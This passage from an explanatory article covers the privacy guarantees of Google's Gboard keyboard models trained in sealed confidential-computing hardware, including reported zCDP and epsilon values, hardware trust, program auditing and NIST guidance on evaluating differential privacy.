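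The system also has to stop the operator from repeating a round. If the operator could crash the program and run the same round again with fresh noise, averaging the two results would reduce the noise by a factor of about 1.4. The key service therefore records the latest release, and the program can't restart from any point before it. For example, a program that releases a model every ten rounds and fails in round 206 can resume from a state saved after any round from 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one.

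Clients still have to trust the hardware from AMD and Intel. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024), which set out the general design, cites an attack called WeSee that used malicious interrupts to break AMD's version. In 2022, Zheng and colleagues used trusted hardware more cautiously, only to check that the server computed the sum correctly. They left the updates masked so that a leak from the hardware would not expose any individual update or raw data.

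Someone also has to read the program to check that it protects privacy, because the hardware only shows that the approved program is running. An example program in the 2026 paper adds a random whole number between −10 and 10 to a running total before releasing it. Such bounded noise gives no useful differential privacy guarantee, yet the hardware would run the program as written. The operator can also supply settings and some private code while the program is running, so auditors have to check that these can't weaken the guarantee.

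### The privacy values Google reports

Daly and colleagues state the newer Gboard budgets in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a measure that makes it easier to add up privacy losses when the noise is Gaussian. A zCDP value of ρ corresponds to a worst-case strength of √(2ρ) over the whole training run, and the formula given earlier converts it to ε. The table uses δ = 10⁻¹⁰, as Google did for its earlier models, and the two values marked "about" are conversions.

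| Gboard models | Reported privacy | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ | Who is trusted to add the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than thirty models launched by 2024 | ε | 0.994 to 13.69 | Google's server |
| Previous English production model | zCDP = 0.641 | About 7.5 | Google's server |
| English model trained in sealed hardware, 2026 | zCDP = 0.215 | About 4.1 | The hardware and the published program |

The guarantee covers everything one device contributes to a training run. For the newest model, the worst-case adversary's best advantage over the whole run is about 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the previous one. An ε of 4.1 still allows one device's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of about 60, so the formal guarantee is only moderate.

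The improvement came from spacing out each device's turns evenly, not from adding more noise. The new system can do this because it collects the data first, while the old one trained on whichever phones were available. In one comparison of 5,000 rounds, this reduced the maximum number of turns per device from eight to three. The new system could reach a zCDP of 0.232 with a noise multiplier of 5.16, whereas the old one would have needed 9.54.

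In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, people typed about as well with the more private model as with the production model on measures such as words per minute. Training took three weeks instead of two months. So far, Google has used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights, far fewer than modern chatbots have.

Google also uses sealed hardware to study how people use AI features on their phones. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model summarises users' data inside the hardware and analysts see only noisy totals. Google uses a user-level ε of 1 to discover common labels. This guarantee is considerably stronger than the newest keyboard model's, but counting labels is also easier than training a model.

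### What a privacy claim should state

Where data are kept doesn't determine how private they are. The sybil attack reconstructs photographs that never leave the device, and Google's newer system protects data that have left it. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch #1/2025* (2025), however, describes federated learning as a promising approach that reduces privacy risks because raw data stay where they are.

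*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, presents the factors behind a privacy guarantee as a pyramid. ε and the unit of privacy are at the top, and they depend on the layers below, which include the correctness of the software, the security of the data and the parties that people have to trust. The same ε can therefore provide very different protection in two systems.

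The full guarantee for the newest English Gboard model is an ε of about 4.1 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for one device's entire contribution to one training run. It holds even against someone who sees every released model and knows all the other devices' data, provided the hardware stays sealed and the published program is correct. If the same phone contributes to the next model, the privacy losses add up.
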